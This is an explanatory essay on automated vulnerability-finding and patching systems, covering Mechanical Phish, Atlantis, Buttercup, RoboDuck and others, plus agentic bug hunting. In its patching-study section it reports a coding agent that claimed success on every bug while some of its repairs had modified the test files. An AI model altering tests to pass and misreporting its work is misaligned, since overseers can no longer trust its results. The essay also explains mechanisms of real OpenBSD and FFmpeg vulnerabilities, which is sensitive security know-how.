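DARPA gave each 2016 finalist 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that when the servers arrived, Shellphish had only a vague idea of what its system, Mechanical Phish, would become, so it built the system to assign machines to jobs as the need arose. The two components they call the system's "brain" were Meister, which decided which analysis jobs to run, and Scriba, which decided which patches and exploits to submit.

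Team Shellphish describes the route from a new program to a submission:

1. Ambassador, the component that communicated with the organisers, downloaded the programs and the state of the game into a shared database.
2. Every analysis tool had a *creator*, a small program that read the database, listed the jobs worth running and gave each one a priority.
3. Meister sorted the jobs by priority and started them from the top until the servers had no processor time or memory to spare.
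4. When a more important job appeared, Meister killed less important ones to make room.
5. Scriba compared the finished patches and exploits, using test results and the organisers' feedback, and passed its choice to Ambassador.

Most of the judgment was in the priorities, which followed rules Shellphish had written beforehand. For example, building an exploit from an unreliable crash got a low priority, and work on a program that the organisers had withdrawn got none.

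*Mechanical Phish* kept no record of its own decisions. Each time it had to decide something, it analysed all the available programs and results from scratch, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), a paper on adding human helpers to the system. Its designers chose this approach to keep the organising components simple, and it also made them easy to restart. If Meister crashed, a new copy could read the database and carry on, leaving jobs running if their creators still requested them. In tests, the system kept exploiting and patching after up to two-thirds of the servers had failed. Shellphish ran five copies of the database on different machines because the system could not recover without it.

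One rehearsal began while the team was moving that database. To avoid missing the session, team members did the orchestrator's job themselves for half an hour, starting the components by hand and keeping the database on a sheet of paper.

Scheduling problems still seem to have kept Mechanical Phish from producing many exploits. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries during the final but produced only 15 exploits. Team Shellphish blames part of the shortfall on a stray line of code that made PovFuzzer refuse any service with several binaries, and the rest on scheduling problems that it never identified. Another job was supposed to fetch new network traffic every minute but instead fetched all the traffic since the start of the game. The download soon took longer than the job's time limit, so the system analysed traffic from only the first 15 rounds. The cluster software also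 started jobs too slowly to keep the servers busy. Faults like these are hard to find until all the components are connected, which the team had put off until the last minute.

### How Atlantis divided its money

The 2025 systems had to plan over a much longer period. Up to eight challenges could be open at once, and new ones arrived before old ones ended. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, started a separate manager for each challenge. The team says this isolation kept a failure on one harness from affecting the others.

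*ATLANTIS* describes a manager that divided the remaining money by the number of challenges still to come and put whatever a challenge left unspent back into the budget for later ones. For example, with $50,000 for models and 50 challenges, the first challenge would get $1,000. If the first ten used only $500 each, $45,000 would remain for the other 40, or $1,125 each.

The team set aside a fifth of the computing budget for running the cluster and applied a similar rule to the rest. It planned on about 1,500 cores for a full scan and 3,000 for a delta scan, which had half as long to run. Each scan would therefore get about 18,000 core-hours, whether it searched a whole codebase or the code around one change. The actual numbers varied with the money left and the number of harnesses.

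Atlantis's designers reserved $500 of the model budget for SARIF reports across the whole contest. They also decided in advance how to divide the rest within each challenge, with 25% going to patching, 37.5% to the bug-finding module that handled both languages, and 37.5% to the module for the challenge's language. The manager gave each module an access key with its own spending limit, so a module that ran out could not take money from another. The models also had limits on how many words they would process per minute, and Atlantis rationed those by module too.

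The modules' results varied much more than their shares of the budget. In C, the two-language module produced 76 proofs that passed the organisers' automatic check, and the C module produced 18. In Java, the two-language module produced eight and the Java module 15. A manager that tracked these results could have moved money toward the two-language module in C and away from it in Java. It is uncertain how much this would have helped, because the modules shared seeds and because a productive module may find less with extra money than a neglected one would with the same amount. The C module also never used more than 15 machines, so it may have had less computing power.

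Atlantis missed at least one repair because of its fixed time limits. It allowed 30 minutes to patch each bug so that dozens of jobs could take turns, and the limit was the same whether an agent was stuck or waiting for the compiler. Zhang and colleagues found that building Wireshark used up most of that time, and that one of Atlantis's own agents could repair, in the laboratory, one of the Wireshark bugs that the system had failed to patch.

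### Ten harnesses, 100 machines and six hours

Suppose a delta scan has ten harnesses, and the system can use 100 machines for the six hours allowed, or 600 machine-hours in total. Under equal shares, each harness gets ten machines, or 60 machine-hours.

A coverage-based rule starts the same way. At the end of each hour, the new allocation depends on which harnesses have reached new code in the last ten minutes. Every harness keeps two machines, and those that reached new code share the other 80 equally. If four harnesses qualify after the first and second hours, each has 22 machines in hours two and three. If only two of them qualify from then on, each of those two has 42 machines in the last three hours.

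| Harnesses | When they stop reaching new code | Machine-hours each, equal shares | Machine-hours each, following coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Not before the deadline | 60 | 180 |
| 2 | In the third hour | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | In the first hour | 60 | 20 |

A bug behind one of the two harnesses that keep making progress might take 100 machine-hours to find. With equal shares, the search would take ten hours, which is four hours too long. If the system instead allocated computing time according to coverage, it would find the bug about six minutes into the fifth hour.

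But one of the six quiet harnesses might reach a bug only after 40 machine-hours. An equal split would find that bug after four hours, while the coverage-based rule would give the harness only 20 machine-hours and miss it.

Ideally, a scheduler would compare chances of success. If *pᵢ*(*m*) is the chance that *m* machine-hours on harness *i* will find a bug, and all bugs are worth the same, the best division is the one that maximises

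*p*₁(*m*₁) + *p*₂(*m*₂) + … + *p*₁₀(*m*₁₀), with *m*₁ + … + *m*₁₀ = 600

Each extra machine-hour on a harness usually adds less than the one before, so an ideal scheduler would keep moving machines until another hour was worth the same on every harness that still had machines. Nobody knows in advance how much another hour will be worth, and the amount of new code a fuzzer reaches is only a rough guide. In the earlier example of a path hidden by URL encoding, a fuzzer could cover the whole decoder and stop reaching new code without having found the bug.

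Allocating machines by coverage makes the system respond to evidence, since nobody told it which two harnesses should get 42 machines. But the designers chose to reward reaching new code, and the rule can only change the number of machines on a harness. It can't replace the sanitizer, write an eleventh harness or hand a stuck harness to a language model unless somebody has added that option.

Atlantis's C module used a real scheduler of this kind, though it relied more on other evidence. For each 20-minute slot, it drew tasks from a queue filled by weighted random choice, so harnesses with higher weights came up more often. It needed to be selective because a six-hour delta scan on 15 machines has only 270 slots. Splitting them evenly among Wireshark's 47 harnesses would give each one fewer than six slots, or just under two hours.

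In delta scans, the module therefore tried to drop harnesses that could not reach the changed code. It compiled each harness before and after the change with settings that strip out unused code. If the two programs were identical, the change could not affect that harness. More precise analysis was slow (several hours for SQLite, in one of the team's tests) and sometimes wrong, so the module started fuzzing at once and adjusted the weights as results came in. A language model played a small part by reading the change and picking a few locations to target, with a priority for each. Ordinary code turned these choices into weights, which influenced how machines were allocated.

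### What the teams spent

| System | Computing | Models | Total | Final score | Points per $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 | 3.8 |
| Buttercup | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 | 5.5 |
| RoboDuck | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 | 6.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 | 2.0 |
| Artiphishell | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 | 2.4 |
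| BugBuster | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 105.0 | 2.6 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $700 | $7,800 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

The spending figures come from *ATLANTIS*. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a slightly higher total of $359,000, of which $82,000 was spent on models. Either way, the teams used less than 40% of the $945,000 available to them. Unspent money earned no points, so a system should have kept spending as long as it had even a small chance of finding another bug. Atlantis's designers explicitly required it to use both budgets in full, but they still left $20,600 of their model credits unspent.

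Among the four systems that ran for most of the contest, Atlantis spent the most and scored the most per dollar. RoboDuck and Buttercup appear the most efficient overall, but both stopped well before the end. Had they kept running, they would have spent more and presumably scored more, so their efficiency over a full run is unknown.

*ATLANTIS* describes a clear correlation between spending and performance. Atlantis ranked first in both and Lacrosse ranked last, but FuzzingBrain, Artiphishell and BugBuster all spent at least as much as Buttercup and RoboDuck and finished below them. Spending on models alone matches the final ranking much better, with only RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain out of order. One likely reason is that patches earned the most points and models wrote the patches, so a system with more bugs to repair spent more on models. If so, the spending was partly a result of success.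 The price of each query also mattered. Buttercup sent its models about three times as much text as Atlantis did but paid less, because it avoided the most expensive models.

### Systems that stopped

Buttercup logged no activity after the third of the seven phases, and RoboDuck logged none after the fourth. Atlantis was visibly ahead by late in the second phase, but Zhang and colleagues found that it built most of its winning margin later, when its closest competitors were logging no activity. The later phases also had the easily triggered bugs in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd, so any system still running had a good chance of finding them.

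Lacrosse used a task distributor written in Lisp to coordinate its fuzzing, analysis and patching. The system ran out of resources and crashed. It used only 8% of its computing budget, which suggests that it took part in little of the contest.

BugBuster kept running, but a fault in how it submitted patches may have lowered its score and rank. As a rough estimate, if it had earned patch and bundle points in the same proportion to its PoV points as Artiphishell did, it would have scored about 197 and come fourth instead of sixth. With Buttercup's proportion, it would have scored about 300 and come second. A patch-submission fault also caused Mechanical Phish's repeated uploads in 2016.

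Artiphishell had the widest range of techniques of any finalist, with 53 components and a custom platform that started them on demand and passed data between them. Zhang and colleagues judge it over-engineered at the expense of reliability, because it missed bugs that basic techniques could handle. They mention a configuration fault as one cause. Atlantis was also a large system with many overlapping parts, so size can't be the whole explanation. Its C module normally ran a fast custom fuzzer. If that fuzzer crashed more than ten times in a slot, the module switched to AFL++, and if AFL++ also failed, to libFuzzer, which was the slowest of the three and the least likely to break.

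Some projects were difficult for every system to handle. Wireshark's 47 harness programs took up 455 megabytes each, or about 21 gigabytes for a single build, and fuzzers often need several builds of the same program. Some systems ran out of disk space or memory before they could test anything.

### Would basic techniques have been enough?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques under real conditions would have ranked in the top three. Their basic techniques are a baseline fuzzer, which found 34 bugs, and a standard patching agent such as Claude Code, which made 33 correct repairs.

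They did not build such a system, but the scoring rules allow a rough check of the claim. A system can normally patch only the bugs it finds. If the bugs it could find and the bugs it could repair overlapped only as much as chance predicts, the combined system would find 34 bugs and repair 18 of them. Submitted immediately, these would earn 248 points, with 68 for PoVs, 108 for patches and 72 for linking them. Answers lost value with time, so to beat RoboDuck's 210.7 the system would have had to submit, on average, within about the first 30% of the time allowed, which is under two hours for a delta scan. The claim is plausible on these assumptions but not certain, especially since the fuzzer found its 34 bugs under favourable laboratory conditions. However, many of the bugs that were easy to trigger were also easy to repair, so the overlap may have been larger than chance, which would raise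 the score.

Third place was also easier to reach because Buttercup and RoboDuck did not run to the end. The finding reflects the finalists' failures as much as the strength of ordinary fuzzing. The finalists still found many bugs that the fuzzer missed, so their advanced techniques were not useless. A team choosing between another clever technique and another month of testing would probably have gained more from the testing.

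### Is a scheduler goal-directed?

There is a reasonable case that Atlantis was pursuing a goal. For six days, its schedulers worked toward the same end by dividing scarce resources among competing jobs, moving machines away from harnesses that no longer looked useful, and holding back money for challenges that had not yet arrived. An observer who assumed that Atlantis was trying to score points would have predicted much of what it did.

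People readily say that a chess program is trying to win, even though it can't invent a new move or redefine checkmate. We can say the same of a scheduler that can't add an action or change the score. It also doesn't matter much that Meister didn't retain its earlier decisions, because a chess program can choose a good move from the current position alone.

The more important difference is that a chess program works out the likely consequences of its moves. Meister ran the jobs with the highest priorities, and Atlantis's managers divided the remaining budget by the number of challenges to come. Neither calculation estimated how many points another machine would earn. The designers had done that reasoning beforehand and written down the results as priorities and percentages. Saying that these schedulers maximised a score therefore describes what their designers wanted more than what the code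 computed.

The closed list of actions still matters, because goal-directedness here includes choosing from an open set. It matters most when something goes wrong. Cluster software can restart a crashed component, but if a bug in the component caused the crash, the new copy will probably crash too. Atlantis's C module had two fallbacks and no other options after the last one, libFuzzer, whereas an engineer trying to score points would have read the error message. *Rise of the HaCRS* points out that the 2016 contest made it very simple for a system to interact with the outside world, and suggests that other settings, such as real cyber warfare, might require much more complex components for this.

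One way to test whether a system is goal-directed is to change its goal. If DARPA had announced halfway through the final that patches would no longer earn points, a system that chose its steps to raise its score would have stopped spending its model budget on them. Atlantis would have kept spending a quarter of its model budget on patching, because that share was a number in its code and nobody was allowed to edit it.

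## Were the finalists pipelines or agents?

Atlantis could not change how much it spent on patching, but the language models inside its patching agents could choose which code to read and when to test a change. Before the AI Cyber Challenge began, two writers had taken nearly opposite positions on how many such choices designers should leave to an AI system.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even very advanced AI could take the form of services. A service performs a defined task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, within a limited time and budget. People or other services can combine the results to complete larger jobs. Drexler counts developing better services among these jobs, so AI could keep improving without anyone building a general agent with long-term goals of its own.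 He expects some services to be agents, but argues that a general agent in charge of everything would offer little that services could not and would be harder to control.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outperform more limited systems. He was responding to an earlier proposal for "tool AIs", which would give people information and leave the action to them. His economic argument is that a tool, unlike an agent, has to wait for a person to act on its advice. He also thinks an agent should be better at reasoning, because it can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop. A system that works only from what its designers supply can't get a fact they left out.

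Drexler's critics also doubt that the services would stay separate, since narrow components may behave like one agent once somebody connects them. Drexler answers that components with different tasks and limits need not form a system with a single goal.

Gwern's economic reason makes no difference within the contests, because none of the systems waited for a person. If his other reason is right, a system should do better when its models choose their own searches and experiments. If Drexler is right, designers can build a strong CRS from narrow parts with budgets and checks, and putting a general agent in charge would add little. An agent that works inside one of those parts fits both views. The views differ on whether models should also choose the stages, divide the budget and decide what to submit. Companies still take sides. Cloudflare (2026), for example, expects the future to lie in architectures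 built around models rather than in single-agent sessions.

### Nine systems, five questions

DARPA gave all nine systems their targets and scoring rules, and its organisers made the final decision on every submission. The table therefore shows which narrower objectives each system could choose for itself and which checks it ran before submitting. For 2025, most of this information comes from Zhang and colleagues.

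| System | Objectives it could choose | What picked the next step | Actions | Limits and memory | Its own checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayhem | Which programs to attack or patch | Designers' rules | Fuzz, solve, rewrite binaries, upload files | About nine hours; saved regression tests | Regression tests |
| Mechanical Phish | Which programs to attack or patch | Hand-written priorities | Fuzz, solve, rewrite binaries, upload files | About nine hours; shared database, no record of decisions | A few fixed inputs |
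| Atlantis | Which suspected bugs to pursue | Code between stages, models inside many | Scripts, debugger, code search, edits | 30 minutes per patch; fixed budget shares | PoVs, tests, model as judge |
| Buttercup | Where a bug might be | Code between stages, models inside some | Scripts, code search, edits | Notes on failed patches | PoVs, tests |
| RoboDuck | Which suspected bugs to pursue | Code between stages, models inside most | Scripts, debugger, special search tools, edits | Turn limits; spending cap per task | PoVs, tests |
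| FuzzingBrain | Which functions look suspicious | Code almost throughout | Scripts, edits | Five attempts per model; 30 minutes per strategy | PoVs, tests |
| Artiphishell | Which suspected bugs to pursue | Code between stages, models inside many | Scripts, grammars, debugger, edits | At least an hour before choosing patches | PoVs, tests, fuzzing, model as judge |
| BugBuster | Very little | Code, with models for seeds and patches | Seeds, edits | Chose patches hourly | PoVs |
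| Lacrosse | Which suspected bugs to patch | Code, with models for seeds and patches | Seeds, edits | Cheap models first, then expensive ones | One PoV, tests |

In all nine systems, code moved the work from one stage to the next. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls Mayhem and Mechanical Phish "rigid, highly engineered analysis pipelines". The 2025 teams kept that outer structure, and most added model-controlled loops inside it.

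Before the results came out, Trail of Bits had sorted the finalists differently, based on interviews with the teams. It described FuzzingBrain and RoboDuck as AI-first, and FuzzingBrain as more so, because models produced about 90% of its proofs and helped write about 90% of its code. But this classification measures how much a team used models. A system can depend almost entirely on models and still leave them few decisions. FuzzingBrain's models, for example, could not decide to look up another function or open a debugger. Having a model write the system's code beforehand also does not show who makes the decisions when the system runs.

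The word "agent" is similarly ambiguous. Trail of Bits credits Lacrosse with 300 to 500 "fuzzing agents", which seem to be ordinary fuzzers under a central manager. It also reports that BugBuster used reinforcement learning to decide which fuzzer to run. Gwern's essay is about systems that learn to act in this way, so BugBuster's scheduler might count as an agent by his standard, though it only chose from a short list of fuzzers.

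### Buttercup: models where older tools fall short

Trail of Bits began by observing that conventional analysis suits some problems and models suit others. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* advises designers to break the problem down, use the best technique for each part, and not expect models to do things they are bad at. The company identified four parts of the system's task: proving vulnerabilities, gathering context about them, writing and checking patches, and coordinating all of this to get the most points from limited resources.

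Its engineers set this division in advance. They used models for jobs that older tools did badly, such as generating fuzzer inputs that had to be valid database queries or file paths. They also used models to write patches, because no conventional tool could repair such a wide range of source code.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Buttercup's designers avoided the most expensive models because they believed a mid-priced one was good enough once they had divided the problem well. Trail of Bits says Buttercup made more than 100,000 requests to models during the final. Its patches ranged from one changed line to more than 300, and the company says the longest was the largest patch in the contest.

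Buttercup was only partly deterministic. Its designers gave models some freedom within a job but did not let them redefine it. When a patch failed, a model-driven agent analysed the failure and gave the other agents new instructions. While writing a PoV, a model also decided where the bug was likely to be.

### RoboDuck: agents at nearly every stage

Theori called its approach "LLM-first" and used fuzzing and conventional static analysis as backup. Some of its engineers had worked on Mayhem and knew the older techniques well. Theori (2025) explains that the team thought LLMs were the most interesting way to build a system, had seen promising results from agents by 2023, and expected its system, RoboDuck, to improve "for free" as the models improved.

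Even so, RoboDuck handled each suspected bug in a fixed order:

1. Static analysis and models list possible bugs. In a full scan, a model reads one function or one large block of code at a time and answers in a single reply, because the codebase is too big for agents to explore.
2. A model rates how likely each report is to be real.
3. An agent examines the best 20% of the reports, or fewer if the task reaches its spending cap.
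4. For each report that survives, three agents using different models race to write a PoV. Meanwhile, another agent writes a patch.
5. When a PoV works, code stops the other two agents and runs the PoV on the patched program. If the program still crashes, patching starts again.

The cost of each step helps explain this order. About 99.9% of the reports from Infer, the static analyser, were false. Rating a report costs about $0.001, while having an agent examine it costs about $0.50. For 10,000 reports, rating them all would cost $10, examining the best 2,000 would cost $1,000, and examining them all would cost $5,000. Even $1,000 was about a team's entire model budget for one challenge, so Theori needed the cap as well.

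Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) compares an agent's task to a maze with many dead ends. The designers' job is to simplify the maze. They can divide it into smaller ones, though this may remove some valid shortcuts, and take away tools that tend to lead the agent astray. Theori says choosing the tools took longer than any other part of developing the agents.

Theori gave its agents narrow tools for searching and reading code. One displayed the definition of a named function, one listed the places that mentioned it, and one showed about 50 lines of a file. If a search returned too much, the tool prompted the agent for a more specific query. In principle, most of the agents needed only two tools, one for writing files and one for running arbitrary commands, but an agent searching the Linux source code for the word "main" that way could get nine megabytes of results, far more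 than a model can take in.

Within these limits, an agent could make real choices. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes a practice run on FreeRDP in which Infer reported little more than a function, a line number and the words "Integer Overflow". An agent had to write an input that triggered the bug. It first used a sub-agent to study the code and find a harness that could reach it. The agent then looked for an existing example to modify, found none, and tried a very simple input. When the sub-agent ran out of turns before answering some of its questions about the code, the agent asked simpler ones. A second sub-agent used a debugger and found that FreeRDP was rejecting the input early because an identifier was missing. The agent corrected the input and eventually produced a PoV, after about 40 minutes and $4.25 of model use.

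Theori's fuzzers had never found this bug, despite running on many cores for many hours. The agent's search for an input was clearly goal-directed, since it chose its own steps and changed them when they failed. But Theori picked this example from a very large collection of logs, and says RoboDuck noticed the bug in several test runs but rarely managed to trigger it.

Another FreeRDP run shows how little the agent controlled outside its own stage. The organisers had planted an obfuscated back door, and an agent wrote an input that made the program crash. The harness printed about 60 kilobytes of text, so the agent received only a message that the output was too large, with no sign that its input had worked. The code around the agent detected the crash, saved the input and stopped the agent.

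Zhang and colleagues found that four teams besides Theori had models write PoVs directly, though Theori thought it was the only one. Theori's RoboDuck differed more from the other systems in how many of its stages contained an agent and in how much of an investigation each agent could direct.

### Rules for submitting

The teams also left few decisions about submissions to the agents. According to Trail of Bits, Team Atlanta disabled Atlantis's ability to patch without a PoV before the final because it feared the accuracy penalty. Theori worked out a formula that allowed RoboDuck up to two of these speculative patches for each patch backed by a PoV.

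If every speculative patch failed and every other patch succeeded, Theori's formula would give an accuracy of one in three. RoboDuck's actual accuracy was close to that, but the match may be a coincidence, because a fixed ratio would not explain why its bad submissions came in bursts.

FuzzingBrain's rules were more detailed. According to Sheng and colleagues, it submitted at most five patches for each vulnerability, or three for a task in which it had no PoV. It discarded a patch that differed from an earlier one by fewer than ten characters, and any second patch for the same crash within three seconds. Models helped to recognise duplicate PoVs only by voting. If two PoVs crashed the program in different places, three models compared the crash reports, and the system treated the PoVs as duplicates if at least two models agreed that they matched.

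FuzzingBrain's designers set a cap of five patches, which allows four bad ones for every good one, or an accuracy of 20%. Its actual accuracy was 23.3%. Since the designers' choice of cap could lead to accuracy this low, the result is weak evidence about what happens when models have too much freedom.

### Did agency win?

Buttercup finished 8.7 points ahead of RoboDuck, a gap smaller than RoboDuck's accuracy penalty, and both systems stopped early. Their final scores are therefore weak evidence of which design was better.

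Java gives a fairer comparison, because both systems were working when nearly all the planted Java bugs came up. RoboDuck earned 106.3 points in Java and Buttercup 63.8, counting every kind of submission and the accuracy penalty. RoboDuck also scored highest of all finalists for Java PoVs, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the strongest result in vulnerability discovery. Theori did not use Infer for Java, so RoboDuck relied more on static analysis by models there than in C.

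This result favours agents, but FuzzingBrain, whose models followed a fixed procedure and had no tools to choose from, scored 29.7 points for Java PoVs, only 1.9 fewer than RoboDuck. An early PoV was worth almost two points, so the difference was about one bug. For finding bugs in Java, using models heavily may have mattered more than giving them control.

RoboDuck had a clearer lead in Java patches, with 49.8 points against 26.7 for Buttercup and 23.5 for FuzzingBrain. Its patching agents may have been better at investigating bugs, but it also submitted far more patches than Buttercup, so some of the lead may come from extra attempts. FuzzingBrain submitted nearly as many patches as RoboDuck but scored less than half as many points.

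In C, Buttercup scored 155.6 and RoboDuck 104.4, even though RoboDuck kept running for one more phase. Zhang and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck malfunctioned on the Wireshark challenges, which contained many of the C bugs.

Atlantis beat both systems by a wide margin, but it combined conventional fuzzers, fixed workflows and agents, so its win does not show whether agents or pipelines work better either. Comparing the two approaches requires testing them on the same bugs with the same models.

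### Four ways to organise a repair

Xu and colleagues ran such a test for patching, using 19 Java bugs from AIxCC delta scans in six Apache projects. For each bug, every system received the source code, the change that introduced the bug, a working PoV, the harness and the project's functional tests. A repair counted if the PoV no longer crashed the program and the tests passed.

They compared four architectures:

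- In the **fixed workflow**, code finds the relevant functions and sends them to a model, which returns new versions. Code then builds and tests the program and returns any errors to the model. This is FuzzingBrain's design.
- The **single agent** has tools for searching, editing, undoing changes and testing, much like those Theori chose. The model decides which to use and when.
- The **multi-agent system** divides the work among agents for gathering code, finding the cause, planning the repair, writing it, testing it and analysing failures. The designers decide which agent may follow which. Buttercup's patcher has a similar structure.
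- **Claude Code**, a general coding agent, can run arbitrary commands and write its own scripts. It can also keep a to-do list and revise it.

The researchers ran the first three with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but ran Claude Code only with Sonnet. The medians below come from their figures for individual repairs and exclude two bugs that fewer than two setups fixed. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

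| Architecture | Repaired with GPT-5 | Repaired with Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens, Sonnet | Median time, Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 37,000 | 12 minutes |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 95,000 | 9 minutes |
| Multi-agent | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 111,000 | 8 minutes |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 | 179,000 | 6 minutes |

Claude Code repaired the most bugs, as Gwern would have expected. It also had a command line, which Theori had avoided, and ran between 4 and 29 commands per bug, often to search the code with scripts it had written. Theori developed its patching agent largely in mid-2024, and later models may be better at using a command line without getting lost. Claude Code also summarises earlier output to save space, which gives it some protection against a nine-megabyte search result.

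But there were only 19 bugs, and the study reports one result for each combination of architecture and model. With the same model, Claude Code repaired five bugs that the single agent missed, and missed two that the single agent repaired. If each of these seven bugs had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 45% of the time. The evidence against the fixed workflow is stronger, because the split was seven to one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

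The other results do not show a steady improvement as models gain control. With GPT-5, the numbers of bugs repaired by the three specialised architectures differed by at most one. Changing the model made a bigger difference to the multi-agent system, which repaired 13 bugs with GPT-5 and 8 with Sonnet. Xu and colleagues' figures give limited support to their conclusion that architecture and the number of iterations matter more than the model's ability alone.

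The multi-agent system also worked much like a fixed pipeline on easy bugs. In eight of its 13 repairs with GPT-5, it went through its main stages once without analysing a failure. The other five needed between eight and 60 calls to its agents. In the run with 60 calls, it repaired a bug in ZooKeeper, a program for coordinating servers, that Claude Code had failed to fix. The faulty code counted the colons in a network address, but it restarted its search from the beginning after each colon, so it kept finding the same one and never finished. The patch made each search start after the colon it had just found.

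Giving an agent more freedom did not always help. The single agent failed on one bug in Tika after reading source code 138 times, making only four edits and never testing a patch. On another bug, it made 66 edits and ran 14 tests without finding a repair.

The systems' token use is hard to compare from medians alone. With GPT-5, the fixed workflow used a median of about 8,000 tokens per repair, the single agent about 10,000 and the multi-agent system about 92,000. Xu and colleagues say that Claude Code used the most tokens overall, but the single agent's average with Sonnet was more than twice Claude Code's because it used more than two million tokens on each of two bugs. Claude Code also had the fastest median time, partly because it did not have to test patches as thoroughly as the specialised systems did.

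The study tested only one part of what a CRS does. No system had to find a bug, prove it, divide a budget or decide whether to submit, so the results cannot show that a general agent would have won the contest. They also don't isolate the effect of giving an agent more freedom. Claude Code also differs from the other systems in its prompts, its handling of long sessions and the amount of engineering behind it, and Anthropic makes both the tool and the model. The researchers built or adapted the other three systems themselves, and a different team might have got better results from the same architectures.

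Experts did not review the repairs by hand either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, experts who did so rejected more than a third of the plausible patches. Claude Code also narrowly beat a specialised agent in that experiment, so both experiments suggest that a general agent can at least match a specialised one when given a proven bug to patch.

Claude Code reported success on all 19 bugs. When Xu and colleagues ran the full test suites, they rejected three of the repairs because the patched program failed the functional tests or Claude Code had modified the test files. FuzzingBrain's models could not have modified the tests, since they only returned new versions of functions and the surrounding code ran the tests. An agent that can run any command may be able to change the tests meant to catch its mistakes, so a pipeline that uses one needs to keep its own copy of those tests where the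 agent can't change it.

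## How do open-ended vulnerability-hunting agents compare?

Xu and colleagues gave Claude Code an already proven bug and asked only for a patch. Outside the contests, several companies and research groups have also asked agents to do the earlier step of finding a vulnerability. They give the agent a program's source code, a shell (a command line where it can run anything) and often a debugger.

Anthropic has published the most detailed example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers tested Mythos Preview, a model at first available only to selected partners. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, ran Claude Code there with Mythos Preview, and prompted it with a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

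### What the agent does next

A typical run goes like this:

1. The model reads some code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program never checks a length it receives from the network.
2. It runs the program to test the hypothesis.
3. If the result is unclear, it adds lines that print intermediate values, or examines the program in a debugger.
4. It revises or drops the hypothesis and goes back to the code.
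5. It ends by reporting that it found no bug, or by writing a bug report with a proof and the steps to reproduce it.

RoboDuck's agent worked in much the same way on FreeRDP, but FuzzingBrain left most of these decisions to ordinary code.

| Decision | FuzzingBrain's basic strategy | Mythos Preview in its container |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to read | Code puts the change and the harness in the prompt | The model opens any file |
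| How to test an idea | Code runs the model's script and passes the result to the harness | The model runs the program however it likes |
| What to do after a failure | Code returns a coverage summary and asks again | The model chooses the next experiment |
| When to stop | After five attempts per model, or 30 minutes | When the model reports a bug or gives up |

The agent still works inside a pipeline. Anthropic's researchers first have a model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Each run then focuses on one file so that hundreds of copies of the agent don't all find the same bug, and the highest-rated files go first. Afterwards, another agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and worth reporting. RoboDuck had a similar pipeline, but Anthropic's agent can use the whole command line during its stage instead of a few narrow search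 tools.

### Two old bugs

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and a receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the missing ranges, called holes. When a new report arrives, the code deletes any hole that the report fills and may add a new one at the end of the list. If one report both deleted the only hole and added another, the code would try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash.

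That should be impossible, because the start of the reported range would have to be both at or before the start of the hole and after the last byte received so far. But OpenBSD never checked that the start was plausible, and it compared two numbers by subtracting them and looking at the sign of the result. The numbers have 32 bits and wrap around, so a start about 2³¹ away from the real values makes both comparisons true. An attacker could therefore crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

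Finding this vulnerability required combining a missing check, an unsafe write and a quirk of arithmetic, each normally harmless. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found it cost under $50, but that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The fairer figure is therefore under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. That is a few hundred dollars per finding, excluding the cost of checking them.

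The second bug was in FFmpeg, a library for processing video, and was 16 years old. FFmpeg divides a frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table's entries have 16 bits, and the value 65,535 means that a position belongs to no slice, but the slice counter can go higher. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the number 65,535, so the decoder treats neighboring positions that belong to no slice as part of it and writes outside its memory. Real frames have only a few slices. A frame with 60,000 slices probably runs the same code as one with 6,000, so code coverage wouldn't guide a fuzzer toward adding more.

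Anthropic thought this FFmpeg bug would be hard to exploit. The search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found other bugs as well.

People have fuzzed FFmpeg for years, so most of the bugs that fuzzers find easily are already gone. An agent's success there is good evidence that it can find bugs fuzzers miss, but much weaker evidence that it would beat a fuzzer on new code, where the easy bugs are still present. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test, an ordinary fuzzer found more than half of the 63 bugs planted for the 2025 final.

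### Google's agent and the use of old bugs

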